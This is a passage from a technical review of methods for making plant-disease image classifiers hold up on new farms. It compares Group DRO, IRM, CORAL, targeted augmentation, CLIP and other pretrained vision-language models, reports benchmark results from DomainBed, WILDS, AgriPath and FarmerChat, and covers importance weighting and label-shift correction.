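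In the pooled images, red soil predicts the diagnosis correctly for 82% of leaves (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), slightly more than the spot does. A model trained in the ordinary way therefore relies on the soil whenever the two cues conflict, and it is right for 90% of leaves on farm A and 10% on farm B.

Group DRO minimizes the worst error across farms, so it trains the model to ignore the soil. A model that relies on the soil misclassifies 90% of leaves on farm B, while a model that uses only the spot on the leaf misclassifies 20% on each farm. No other rule has a lower worst-case error.

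Invariant risk minimization (IRM) also drops the soil color, because no single classifier that uses it can be best for both farms. Of the leaves in front of red soil, 90% are diseased on farm A and 10% on farm B. IRM can keep the spot, because 80% of spotted leaves are diseased on each farm and the same classifier is best for both.

CORAL is less reliable here. Spots and red soil each appear in half the photographs on both farms, so either feature alone incurs no penalty. But they tend to occur together on farm A and separately on farm B, so their covariance differs between the farms, and a strong enough penalty forces the network to drop one of them. The network keeps whichever feature gives the lower classification loss. Farm A dominates that loss, so the network drops the spots.

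If both farms supplied equal numbers of photographs, the soil would match the diagnosis half the time, and ordinary training would produce a model that ignores it. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, minimizing the worst domain's loss is equivalent to ordinary training with different weights on the domains, and in this example the right weights are equal.

The next table adds two cases in which the soil gives the same hint on both farms, each with equal numbers of photographs. It assumes that each method works exactly as intended.

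| Soil agrees with diagnosis, farm A / farm B | Ordinary training | Group DRO, by farm | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10%, mostly A's photographs | Follows soil | Drops soil | Drops spot | Drops soil |
| 90% / 80% | Follows soil | Uses both | Drops spot | Drops soil |
| 90% / 90% | Follows soil | Follows soil | Follows soil | Follows soil |

In the second case, only IRM finds the right cue. In the third, the soil predicts disease as consistently across the farms as the spot does, so comparing the farms cannot show that the soil's link to disease is accidental. Group DRO could still learn to ignore the soil if someone had recorded it and made diseased leaves on dark soil a separate group. The team would have to suspect the soil in advance and have some photographs that don't fit the pattern.

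### How the choice of settings decides the result

Arjovsky and colleagues tested a version of the second case with handwritten digits. They trained networks to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, after flipping a quarter of the labels and colouring each digit red or green. Colour agreed with the label for 80% of images in one training domain, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test domain. Ordinary training gave 17.1% accuracy in the test domain, below the 50% expected from guessing. IRM gave 66.9%, and a network that saw only greyscale images reached 73.0%.

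This success did not carry over to a broader comparison. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a testbed that runs nine training methods on seven image datasets under the same conditions. The datasets include these coloured digits, photographs from wildlife cameras, and PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. In each run, they held out one domain and trained on the others. They tried 20 combinations of settings per method and trained 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets.

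| How they chose the settings | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused images from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 63.8% | 63.9% | 62.9% | 61.8% |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.1% | 69.2% | 68.4% |

No method in the study beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. The researchers' version of ordinary training also beat the best results that earlier papers reported for specialized methods on four standard datasets. They suspect this was due to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, so part of the apparent progress in earlier papers may have come from weak baselines. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits this result with turning the field's attention to rigorous evaluation.

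How settings are chosen matters most for IRM on the coloured digits. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using images from the test domain, IRM averaged 70.2% over the held-out domains and ordinary training averaged 58.5%. When they used images from the training domains instead, IRM averaged 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%.

In the original experiment, giving up colour lowered accuracy in the training domains, where IRM scored 70.8% and ordinary training 87.4%. This suggests that a developer who chooses λ by accuracy on familiar farms will tend to choose a weak penalty, which leaves the shortcut in place. Choosing λ by accuracy on the test domain requires labels that a developer doesn't have in domain generalization. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include that option only to show what better selection might achieve, and they consider a method incomplete unless it specifies how to choose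 its settings.

Choosing settings on a held-out training domain comes closer to the real task, but it requires enough domains. The coloured digits have only three. One is held out for the test and another for choosing settings, so each trial model trains on a single domain and IRM has no second domain to compare it with. IRM scored 36.3% and ordinary training 34.2%.

### WILDS and the unseen wheat regions

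The WILDS benchmark tests the methods on more realistic shifts and usually on many more domains. Koh and colleagues also chose settings on validation domains separate from the training and test domains. In the wheat-head task, they trained detectors on 18 photography sessions in Europe, chose settings on sessions in Asia and Africa, and tested on 21 sessions in Australia and North America.

| Task | Tested on | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
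|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species | New cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumours in tissue | New hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Genetic changes in cells | New experiments | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Activity of molecules | New molecular structures | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| Wheat heads | New continents | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| Toxic online comments | Worst subgroup | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

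The metrics differ between rows, so only scores within a row are comparable. Koh and colleagues omitted CORAL and IRM for wheat because neither is easy to apply to object detection. The benchmark's other four tasks combine new domains with changed proportions of familiar ones, and ordinary training scored best on all four.

The 3.3-point gap on wheat is only suggestive, because each method had just three training runs and their scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points. Still, there is no sign that Group DRO helped. It concentrates on the hardest European sessions, which may be hard for reasons that have little to do with wheat in Australia.

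The penalties can also keep a model from learning the task well. On the molecules, average precision on the training data was 36.1% with ordinary training, 20.0% with CORAL and 15.9% with IRM.

The comments task is the exception, and it fits Group DRO's assumption. Koh and colleagues grouped comments by whether they mention a given demographic identity and whether they are toxic. Every group appears in training, but some are small, so ordinary training gives them little weight. Ordinary training averaged 92.2% accuracy over all comments but only 56.0% on the worst group, which Group DRO raised to 70.0%. CORAL and IRM also improved worst-group accuracy, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to their implementation, which showed the models more examples from the minority groups.

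Sagawa and colleagues had earlier found a similar benefit with birds. They pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water or land backgrounds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. Ordinary training averaged 97.3% accuracy but scored 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background. Group DRO raised the worst score to 86.0%, with an average of 93.2%. They had to stop training early to get this result, because a large network can eventually fit every training image. The loss is then close to zero in every group, which leaves almost no worst-group loss to reduce.

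For crops, this supports using Group DRO when a known combination, such as early blight on an uncommon variety, is rare in the training set, but not when a farm's conditions are missing from the set.

### Too few domains

With only a few farms, many accidental correlations will look stable across them. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) calculate how many domains IRM needs in a simplified linear model, assuming unlimited images from each domain. If d_e features vary between domains, IRM finds the right predictor only with more than d_e domains. With d_e or fewer, it relies on some of the varying features. A predictor that uses only the varying features can even have a lower training loss than the right one.

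A leaf photograph varies with the cultivar, growth stage, light, camera and much else, and each of these may involve several features. By this standard, two or three collections are far too few. Arjovsky and colleagues are more optimistic because two training domains were often enough in their experiments. But those experiments used simple, deliberately built shortcuts, so they are weak evidence about farm photographs.

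Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that non-linear models, such as neural networks, can satisfy the penalty almost perfectly on the training domains and still rely on varying features in a domain far from them. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) points out that several predictors may be invariant, and that the one that does best on the training domains may do badly on a new one.

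Training for too much invariance can also do harm. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites work arguing that aggressive invariance training often discards features that help tell classes apart. For example, a crop's growth stage differs between fields but can help rule out some diseases.

### Randomizing a known nuisance

Supporters can reply that a team often knows which features are accidental and does not need an algorithm to find them. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, randomize those features but keep useful ones that also vary between domains. Flipping and cropping images usually leaves the accidental features untouched, while randomizing everything specific to a domain also destroys useful information.

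Their method for wildlife cameras cuts out the animal and pastes it onto a background from another photograph. This varies incidental details, such as the particular trees behind the animal. Habitat does help identify a species, since elephants do not live in Guatemalan forests, so they use only backgrounds from cameras that have also recorded the same species. For tissue slides, they vary the stain colour, which differs between hospitals, and leave the shape of the cells unchanged. The table compares the scores of these methods on new domains with those of the best alternative method.

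| Task | Best alternative | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Animal species, new cameras | 33.3% | 36.5% |
| Tumours, new hospital | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| Bird calls, new microphones | 31.8% | 37.8% |

The tumour result is striking because the training images came from only three hospitals. Gao and colleagues explain such gains with a linear model. In their model, when there are fewer domains than domain-dependent features, accidental links between features and labels remain however many images each domain has. Randomizing the accidental features leaves fewer to separate from the useful ones, so fewer domains are enough.

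In the two-farm example, a team could paste every leaf onto red or dark soil at random. Soil color would then match the diagnosis half the time, and a model trained the ordinary way would learn to ignore it, even in the third case, where every other method failed. The rule for wildlife backgrounds would not work if each disease came from a different farm, because it would keep each leaf on soil from its own farm. The team would have to mix backgrounds across diseases.

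Pasting also leaves any colour cast on the leaf itself. Randomizing leaf colour as well could hide yellowing, which is a real symptom. Nogami and colleagues warn that generated images can lack the diversity needed to cover unseen fields.

### Weight averaging and recent results

Some of the best later scores come from SWAD, a method that does not compare domains. It averages the weights that a network had at many points during training to find a solution whose loss barely changes when the weights change slightly. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists 88.1% for SWAD on PACS and 85.5% for ordinary training. On VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, SWAD scores 79.1% and ordinary training scores 77.5%.

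Differences of this size are unreliable. The same paper lists CORAL's published score on PACS as 86.2%, but its own run of CORAL scored 82.9%. That 3.3-point gap is larger than SWAD's advantage over ordinary training. In the later DomainBed results that *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) reproduces for PACS, IRM scored 83.5% and Group DRO 84.4%, both below ordinary training.

*Domain-Aware Pruning* names SWAD and MIRO as the methods that set the standard on DomainBed. MIRO keeps a network's features close to those of a pretrained model. The paper also cites evidence that some gains credited to large pretrained models come from similar images in their pretraining data. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) quotes a result in which a simpler method, ERM++, outperformed all recent methods on the same benchmark. ERM++ is a better-tuned version of ordinary training. *Posterior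 Drift* itself proposes giving the model information about the domain when it makes a prediction, so that it can treat the same cue differently in different places.

There are fewer results on crops, and they offer little support for the specialized methods. In Paul's rice experiments, simple augmentation helped more consistently than training on two collections. Koh and colleagues trained their wheat detectors without augmentation and suggest that adding it could narrow the gap. On the first release of the wheat dataset, however, detectors trained with augmentation still lost accuracy in new regions.

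## The case for large pretrained models

Supporters of large pretrained models think that models make errors on field photographs because their training images show too few kinds of scene. PlantVillage has no photographs with soil behind the leaf. A large pretrained model's training data contains hundreds of millions of web pictures, including pictures of gardens and hands, shaded and blurred pictures, and pictures taken on cheap phones, so a farmer's photograph should resemble some of them. *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis* takes this view and recommends such models for varied fields where nobody has labelled images. Taori and colleagues found that larger and more varied training sets gave the most consistent robustness, which also supports this view.

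However, few plant pictures on the web come with a correct diagnosis, so a model may be trained on images of most field conditions and still not learn to tell diseases apart.

### Learning from captions

CLIP (contrastive language-image pretraining), which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known model of this kind. It is a vision-language model with two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, the vector v, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector t with the same number of entries. Both vectors are scaled to length 1, and their dot product v·t is high when the picture and caption match.

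Training uses batches of N pictures with their captions. The loss for picture i is

−log [ exp(vᵢ·tᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·tⱼ / τ) ]

where the sum runs over all N captions and τ controls how strongly the loss punishes near misses. The loss is small when a picture matches its own caption much better than it matches the others. A second term does the same for each caption against all the pictures. This is called contrastive training. It needs no annotators, but it mainly teaches distinctions that captions make. "Tomatoes in my garden" helps a model to recognize tomatoes and gardens, but not to tell early blight from late blight.

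In zero-shot classification, a developer uses the trained model without any labelled examples. The developer writes a few descriptions of each class, such as "a photo of a potato leaf with late blight", and the model picks the class c with the highest total match:

S_c = Σₖ v·t_{c,k}

Adding a disease takes only a few new sentences.

Linear probing needs labelled images. The developer leaves the image encoder unchanged and trains one linear layer to predict the class from v. With 65 classes and a version of CLIP that has 427 million weights, the added layer has about 50,000 weights.

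Generative vision-language models, such as chat assistants that accept pictures, pass the image encoder's output to a language model, which writes the answer as text.

### Accuracy on the line

A large model may do better on field photographs only because it is more accurate on images in general. Effective robustness corrects for this by measuring how far a model's accuracy on shifted images exceeds what its accuracy on the standard test set predicts.

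That prediction is possible because of a regularity often called "accuracy on the line". If each model is a point on a graph, with standard accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other, models trained on similar data tend to fall near a single line. The line is usually straighter when both axes show the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

log(a₂ / (1 − a₂)) ≈ m log(a₁ / (1 − a₁)) + b

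Here a₁ and a₂ are the standard and shifted accuracies, and m and b are the line's slope and intercept. Suppose a shift divides the odds of a correct prediction by four. A model with 80% standard accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 1 to 1, or 50% accuracy. A model with 90% standard accuracy falls to 69%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted images, but both lie on the line and have an effective robustness of zero. A model with 80% standard accuracy and 62% shifted accuracy would have an effective robustness of 12 points. Agreement between models often follows a similar line, which can be used to estimate accuracy without labels.

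*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments indicating that a model's distance from the line depends mainly on what its training data contain, and much less on the architecture, the loss or the number of images.

### AgriPath

*AgriPath* (Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia, 2026) compares large pretrained models with conventional networks on crop diseases. It combines twelve public datasets into a collection of 111,307 photographs, covering 16 crops and 65 crop-and-disease classes, and marks each photograph as a laboratory or field image. The experiments use a more balanced subset of 28,482 photographs.

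The researchers tested three families of models. They retrained the last stage of two convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. They used linear probing for two contrastive models, CLIP and SigLIP. For three generative models, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to a model's existing weights. Any answer that did not name a valid class counted as wrong.

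They trained each model on laboratory photographs alone, on field photographs alone, and on both together. The table gives macro-F1 as a percentage.

| Model | Mixed training: lab | Mixed training: field | Lab-only training: lab | Lab-only training: field | Field-only training: field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.2 | 69.9 | 96.7 | 4.3 | 73.2 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 97.1 | 74.6 | 97.5 | 6.3 | 78.8 |
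| SigLIP | 93.1 | 72.9 | 94.9 | 13.5 | 75.6 |
| CLIP | 95.6 | 74.5 | 95.8 | 11.0 | 77.0 |
| SmolVLM-500M | 92.9 | 68.7 | 94.5 | 18.3 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 92.0 | 74.5 | 88.8 | 23.8 | 73.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92.8 | 78.4 | 94.1 | 24.6 | 73.8 |

After training on laboratory photographs, the generative models did best on field photographs and the convolutional networks did worst, although the convolutional networks had the highest laboratory scores. Mooraj and colleagues trained each of the two convolutional networks with nine combinations of settings. The resulting 18 networks had F1 scores of 94.4 to 98.1 on laboratory photographs and 3.5 to 7.6 on field photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 94.1 and 24.6, so its field score was 17 to 21 points above those of networks with similar laboratory scores. This gap is a rough measure of effective robustness, using F1 instead of accuracy.

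A field score of 24.6 is still far too low to be useful. Adding field photographs to the training set raised the score to 78.4, a much larger gain than any change of model produced.

ConvNeXt-Tiny, trained only on field photographs, has the highest field score in the table, 78.8. It has 28 million weights, about a three-hundredth as many as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its 0.4-point lead is too small to be meaningful, since changing the settings moved its score by several points, but the table provides no evidence that the larger model is better once field photographs are available.

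The four models outside the generative family scored higher on field photographs when trained only on field photographs than when trained on a mix of field and laboratory photographs. The same was true for 16 of the 18 matched pairs of convolutional runs, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Training on laboratory photographs may lead models to rely on cues that fail in the field. The scoring could also contribute, because common software averages F1 over every class that appears in either the true labels or the predictions. A model with mixed training may sometimes predict a disease that has no field photographs, which would add an F1 of 0 to the average. A model trained only on field photographs is very unlikely to predict that disease. Mooraj and colleagues do not specify which classes they averaged over.

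### Classes the lab-trained models never saw

The fall to 4.3 is partly a result of how the collection was assembled. Its laboratory photographs come from PlantVillage (38 classes), a rice dataset (four classes) and an olive dataset (three classes). About 20 of the 65 classes therefore have no laboratory photographs, so a classifier trained only on laboratory photographs has no examples of them.

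If the field score averages over all 65 classes, 20 zeros limit it to 69%, even for a model that is perfect on the rest. If only 50 classes have field photographs and the score averages over just those, the limit is 60%, and leaving out the 20 zeros would raise ResNet-50's score from 4.3 to about 7. The missing classes therefore explain some of the fall, but ResNet-50 also did badly on diseases it had trained on.

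But that correction is too small, because photographs of the missing classes also lower the scores of the others. The balancing rule aimed for equal numbers of laboratory and field photographs in classes that had enough of both. Classes with only field photographs could fill their quota with those, so they can have twice as many field test images. A lab-trained classifier will mislabel nearly all of these images, and each mistake lowers its precision for a disease it was trained on.

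The gap between model families is also hard to interpret. A generative model can name a disease that was missing from its laboratory training data because it may have learned the name in pretraining. Some of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's advantage could therefore come from diseases that the other models could not have learned. This would be useful to a farmer, but it would not show that the model is better at ignoring backgrounds.

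Mooraj and colleagues also compared the families on 12 classes that had balanced training images and at least 11 field test photographs each.

| Family | Field F1, balanced classes | Fall from lab to field | Field F1, mostly lab classes | Fall from lab to field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.820 | 0.118 | 0.721 | 0.264 |
| Contrastive | 0.792 | 0.147 | 0.722 | 0.232 |
| Generative | 0.824 | 0.106 | 0.766 | 0.182 |

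These scores must come from models with mixed training. Twelve classes with an F1 of 0.82 would alone bring the average over 65 classes to at least 0.15, and ResNet-50 scored only 0.043 after laboratory training. The table therefore does not show how much of the lab-only collapse would remain with balanced classes, but it helps explain the smaller fall after mixed training. ResNet-50 lost 27 points across the whole collection, while the convolutional family lost only 12 on the balanced classes.

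The convolutional and generative families performed almost equally well on the balanced classes, but the generative model was ahead by about 0.045 on the eight classes with mostly laboratory photographs. Large-scale pretraining seems to help most when field photographs are scarce, although the evidence is weak, with only eight classes and at most 23 field test images in each.

### Why CLIP did well on potato leaves

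Zero-shot CLIP scored a macro-F1 of 14.3% on AgriPath's combined test set, where random guessing scored 1.9%. SigLIP scored 0.2%. *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis* reaches a much more favourable conclusion about CLIP. Zero-shot CLIP scored 66.3% on its field photographs of potato leaves and beat every model trained on PlantVillage. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, scored 61.4%, and three convolutional networks scored between 30% and 34%.

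The potato test had only three classes: early blight, late blight and healthy. Guessing evenly among them would score about 32%, so the convolutional networks did no better than chance. CLIP scored about halfway between guessing and a perfect score. On AgriPath, a larger version of CLIP got only an eighth of the way from guessing to perfect, so the potato test's higher guessing score does not explain the whole difference between CLIP's results on the two tests.

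More classes also mean more diseases that look alike. *SAGE* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Sonnet received only a photograph and a list of possible diseases. It was right for 92.5% of mango images with four classes, 52.3% of tomato images with 20, 42.0% of maize images with 30 and 31.1% of soybean images with 25. Each crop had only 40 to 88 test images, and the crops differ in other ways. But Mooraj and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the options for the same photographs. Without further training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 10.6% when choosing from all 65 classes and 66.9% when choosing from four options.

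The descriptions were also worded differently. For AgriPath, the researchers inserted the name of each disease into a few standard sentences. The potato experiment used six descriptions per class, with details such as "concentric brown spots surrounded by yellow halos". Web captions probably mention brown spots more often than they correctly name a plant disease.

The potato test set may also favor CLIP, because 281 of the 945 photographs came from the internet and some of those could have been in CLIP's training data.

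The vision transformer did better than CLIP on other metrics. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random image of a class than to a random image of another class. The transformer's AUC was 0.87 to 0.89, and CLIP's was 0.80. Its Matthews correlation, a measure of overall agreement between predicted and true labels, was 0.589, compared with 0.491 for CLIP. Label shift may explain the transformer's lower macro-F1. Only 7% of its training images were healthy leaves, compared with 28% of the test images, so it may have separated the classes well but labeled too few leaves as healthy.

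### Generalization or coverage

If CLIP does well on an unusual kind of picture, it may have learned something that carries over from other pictures, or it may have trained on many pictures of exactly that kind. The difference matters for a grower whose conditions rarely appear in pictures on the web.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this with renditions, meaning drawings, paintings and other pictures without natural texture. CLIP models recognize objects in renditions far better than networks trained on ImageNet do, and many researchers had taken this as evidence of generalization. But web collections contain many drawings. An earlier study had removed near-copies of the test images from the training data and found that CLIP still did well, although at least 11 million renditions remained in that data.

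The team labelled 19,000 web images by hand and trained classifiers to sort the other 200 million or so. They kept only the images the classifiers sorted with high confidence, which left 57 million natural photographs and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on test sets they had cleaned the same way.

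| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. The proportional drop was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding photographs did not close the gap. The models still generalized somewhat, since 17.8% accuracy is well above guessing on tests with hundreds of classes, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

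This result is less discouraging for crop inspection than it first appears, because field images are photographs, and the model trained only on photographs was as robust as the others on new collections of photographs. The web has plenty of pictures of leaves in sunlight, so a pretrained model should handle an ordinary phone picture fairly well. The web probably has far fewer pictures taken by flash from a moving sprayer, or of apple leaves coated in copper sulfate. For such pictures, the experiment gives little reason to expect web pretraining to replace local training images.

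### How fine-tuning can erode robustness

Fine-tuning can undo some of what a pretrained model learned. If the new images all come from a laboratory, training can strengthen shortcuts such as the colour of the paper behind the leaf. A feature that separates leaves from soil does not affect the loss on these images, so training can damage it while adjusting the weights for other reasons.

A newly added classification layer can increase the damage that fine-tuning does to a pretrained encoder. The new layer's weights start out random, so its early errors cause large and mostly pointless changes in the encoder. Developers can limit this by first training the new layer with the encoder frozen, then fine-tuning the whole network in small steps.

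Freezing the encoder throughout training preserves its features, but the final layer can still rely on the wrong ones. In AgriPath, CLIP and SigLIP with frozen encoders scored only 11.0 and 13.5 on field images after training on laboratory images. Paul also found little benefit from a frozen DINOv2 in experiments on rice.

Weight interpolation is another way to limit the damage. The developer fine-tunes the model as usual and then mixes the old and new weights:

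θ(α) = (1 − α) θ_pretrained + α θ_fine-tuned

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. In a linear model, mixing the weights gives the same result as mixing the two models' scores. Suppose we photograph two diseased leaves in a field, and a positive score means "diseased".

| | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Halfway (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious lesion, soil behind the leaf | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
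| Faint lesion, plain sky behind the leaf | −0.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |

The pretrained model misses the faint lesion, and the fine-tuned model makes an error because of the soil. The model with weights halfway between theirs classifies both cases correctly because each original model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Deep networks are not linear, but a similar effect often occurs when fine-tuning has not moved the weights far.

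This works only if the pretrained model is already useful for the task. Zero-shot CLIP is useful on three potato classes, but it scored 14.3% on AgriPath's 65 classes, so there is much less to preserve there. Choosing α is also difficult without field images, because values close to 1 will usually score best on laboratory photographs.

### Frontier models on crop diagnosis in 2026

Newer assistants have trained on far more images and text than CLIP. The most realistic test of them uses photographs that farmers sent to FarmerChat, an advisory service that the nonprofit Digital Green runs mainly in Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Nigeria. *Configurable Multi-Stage Vision Pipeline for Crop Disease and Pest Diagnosis* (Ganesh, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2026) compares general models with smaller ones trained on the service's own images. It tests crop identification on 10,335 photographs and diagnosis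 on 7,636 of them.

| Model | Crop correct | Diagnosis correct | No diagnosis given |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaViT-Base, trained on FarmerChat images | 95.4% | 73.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.3% | 40.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.2% | 39.1% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, before fine-tuning | 73.3% | 13.0% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuned on FarmerChat images | 94.7% | 33.0% | 41.3% |

The general models usually recognized the crop in difficult photographs, but they were much worse at naming the problem. This fits the idea that web training data covers field conditions better than it covers diseases.

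The 33-point gap in diagnostic accuracy between DaViT-Base and GPT-5.4 probably overstates the difference in skill, partly because Ganesh and colleagues counted refusals as errors. When GPT-5.4 gave a diagnosis, it matched the reference label about 70% of the time, compared with about 46% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reference labels came from a vote among five AI models, not from plant pathologists. GPT-5.4 was one of the five, which favours it, but DaViT-Base was trained on labels produced in the same way and may partly have learned to reproduce the panel's biases. DaViT-Base also benefited from training and test images that came from the same service. Its 73.3% accuracy therefore supports training on local images but doesn't show how well the model would perform elsewhere.

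Roy, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *MACE*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on ten crops. For each crop, they held out one whole image collection. The model always received the photograph, a list of possible diseases and notes on their symptoms. In a second condition, it also received written descriptions of four similar cases from the other collections, with their known diagnoses.

| Method | Images from the same collections as the cases | Images from a held-out collection |
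|---|---|---|
| Claude with symptom notes | 42.8% | 50.7% |
| Claude with notes and four labelled cases | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| Copying the label of the most similar image | 52.5% | 38.2% |

Using DINOv2 to find the most similar image and copying its label worked much less well on a new collection than on familiar ones. Claude with symptom notes did not get worse on the new collection, which supports the case for pretrained models. Adding labelled cases improved Claude's results by 19 points on familiar collections but by only 6 on new ones.

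Seven of the ten held-out collections came from Bugwood, a public online library of plant and pest photographs. With symptom notes alone, Claude was 12.9 points more accurate on these than on the other three. Bugwood's images may be clearer, but they could also have been in Claude's training data, in which case its accuracy on them would again reflect coverage.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did poorly on a broader test. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) evaluated eight of them, including 2026 releases added in a later revision of the paper. The best score was 54.9% with multiple-choice questions and 35.6% with open questions. A small conventional network trained on ten labelled images per class scored 77.3%. The network had the advantage of training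 on images from the same datasets as the test, and it chose only among the classes in each image's dataset.

The weakness may lie more in naming a disease than in representing its visual signs. In a later study, *Vision-language models see more about agriculture than they report*, Ranario, Smith and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to the image encoders of several models. The probe on Gemma 4 31B's encoder separated disease classes with a macro-F1 of 0.68, about the same as for DINOv3, a leading vision-only model. But the classes came from 118 datasets, and the probe was trained and tested on images from the same datasets. If the encoder's features indicate which dataset a photograph came from, the probe could rule out most of the wrong classes without using any information about the lesion. The result therefore shows that the features contain enough information to sort these images,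 but not that they would separate the same diseases on a new farm.

Researchers have also built agricultural versions of such models, including AgroGPT and Agri-LLaVA, by training general models on farm images and conversations. In the FarmerChat comparison, fine-tuning a Qwen model helped a great deal with crops, but most of its diagnoses were still wrong. Its training labels were partly unreliable, however, because some contained answers from the service's existing diagnosis tool.

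General models are also still improving. In *SAGE*, switching to a stronger version of Claude raised accuracy more than adding symptom notes or reference images did. By the end of 2026, a stronger model than either GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.5 Flash was available.

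## The case for adapting on unlabelled field images

A phone app or sprayer camera collects field photographs from its first day of use. The photographs cost almost nothing, but having a pathologist label them is expensive, so supporters of adaptation want models to learn from them without labels. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* that hundreds of agricultural research institutes collect terabytes of unlabelled field images.

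Unlabelled photographs show what the field looks like, but not which disease each leaf has. An adaptation method therefore has to rely on an assumption about how the training and field images are related.

### Reweighting the training images

Under pure covariate shift, p(y | x) is the same in both places, so the expected loss in the field can be rewritten as an average over the training distribution:

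E_q[ℓ] = Σₓ q(x) E[ℓ | x] = Σₓ p(x) · (q(x) / p(x)) · E[ℓ | x] = E_p[w(x) ℓ], where w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

In importance weighting, a developer multiplies the loss on each labelled training image by w(x), which is how many times as common that kind of image is in the field as in the training set.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 training images are dark, but half of the images in the field are. Each bright image gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 5/9 and each dark one a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, so both groups now contribute equally. The cost is that the result depends heavily on 100 images. The effective sample size is

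(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 1,000² / (900 × (5/9)² + 100 × 5²) = 360

If there were only 10 dark images, each would get a weight of 50 and the effective sample size would fall to about 40. If there were none, p(x) would be zero for every dark image, and no weighting of the bright images could represent them.

Nobody knows p and q, so developers often train a second classifier to tell training images from field images. If it is trained on equal numbers of each, its odds that an image comes from the field estimate w(x). This works when the two sets overlap, but laboratory and field photographs of leaves barely overlap. Xiang, Shi and Zhu (2026), in *Quantifying the reliability gap in cross-domain plant disease classification*, compared PlantVillage with PlantDoc class by class and found that average colour saturation differed by 3.9 standard deviations. A classifier could separate such collections almost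 perfectly and would give nearly every laboratory image a weight close to zero.

### Estimating the disease rate from the alarms

Label shift is easier to correct, because a model's error rates within each class stay the same. Lipton and colleagues' method starts from a confusion matrix, which records how often the model gives each answer for each true class. Let C_ij be the share of labelled test images from the source domain with prediction i and true class j, and let μ_i be the share of field images with prediction i. The unknown weights w_j = q(y = j) / p(y = j) then satisfy

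Σⱼ C_ij w_j = μ_i for every class i

Take the earlier detector with 95% sensitivity and specificity, which its developers tested on equal numbers of diseased and healthy leaves. In a new field, it raises an alarm for 68 of 1,000 unlabelled photographs. The equations are

0.475 w_diseased + 0.025 w_healthy = 0.068
0.025 w_diseased + 0.475 w_healthy = 0.932

and the solution is 0.04 and 1.96. Half of the test leaves were diseased, so the estimated disease rate in the field is 0.5 × 0.04, or 2%. The developer can retrain with these weights or simply multiply the detector's probabilities by them and rescale.

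The estimate is rough, since sampling error with 1,000 photographs allows a rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.7%. The error can be larger if the images have changed too. If soil in the background lowers specificity to 85%, for example, the detector raises 166 alarms, and the same equations give a disease rate of 13% when the true rate is still 2%.

### A bound on the error in the field

When the images themselves change, many methods try to make the network's features look alike in both domains. The usual justification is a bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010, in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any classifier h that a given kind of model can represent,

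ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + λ

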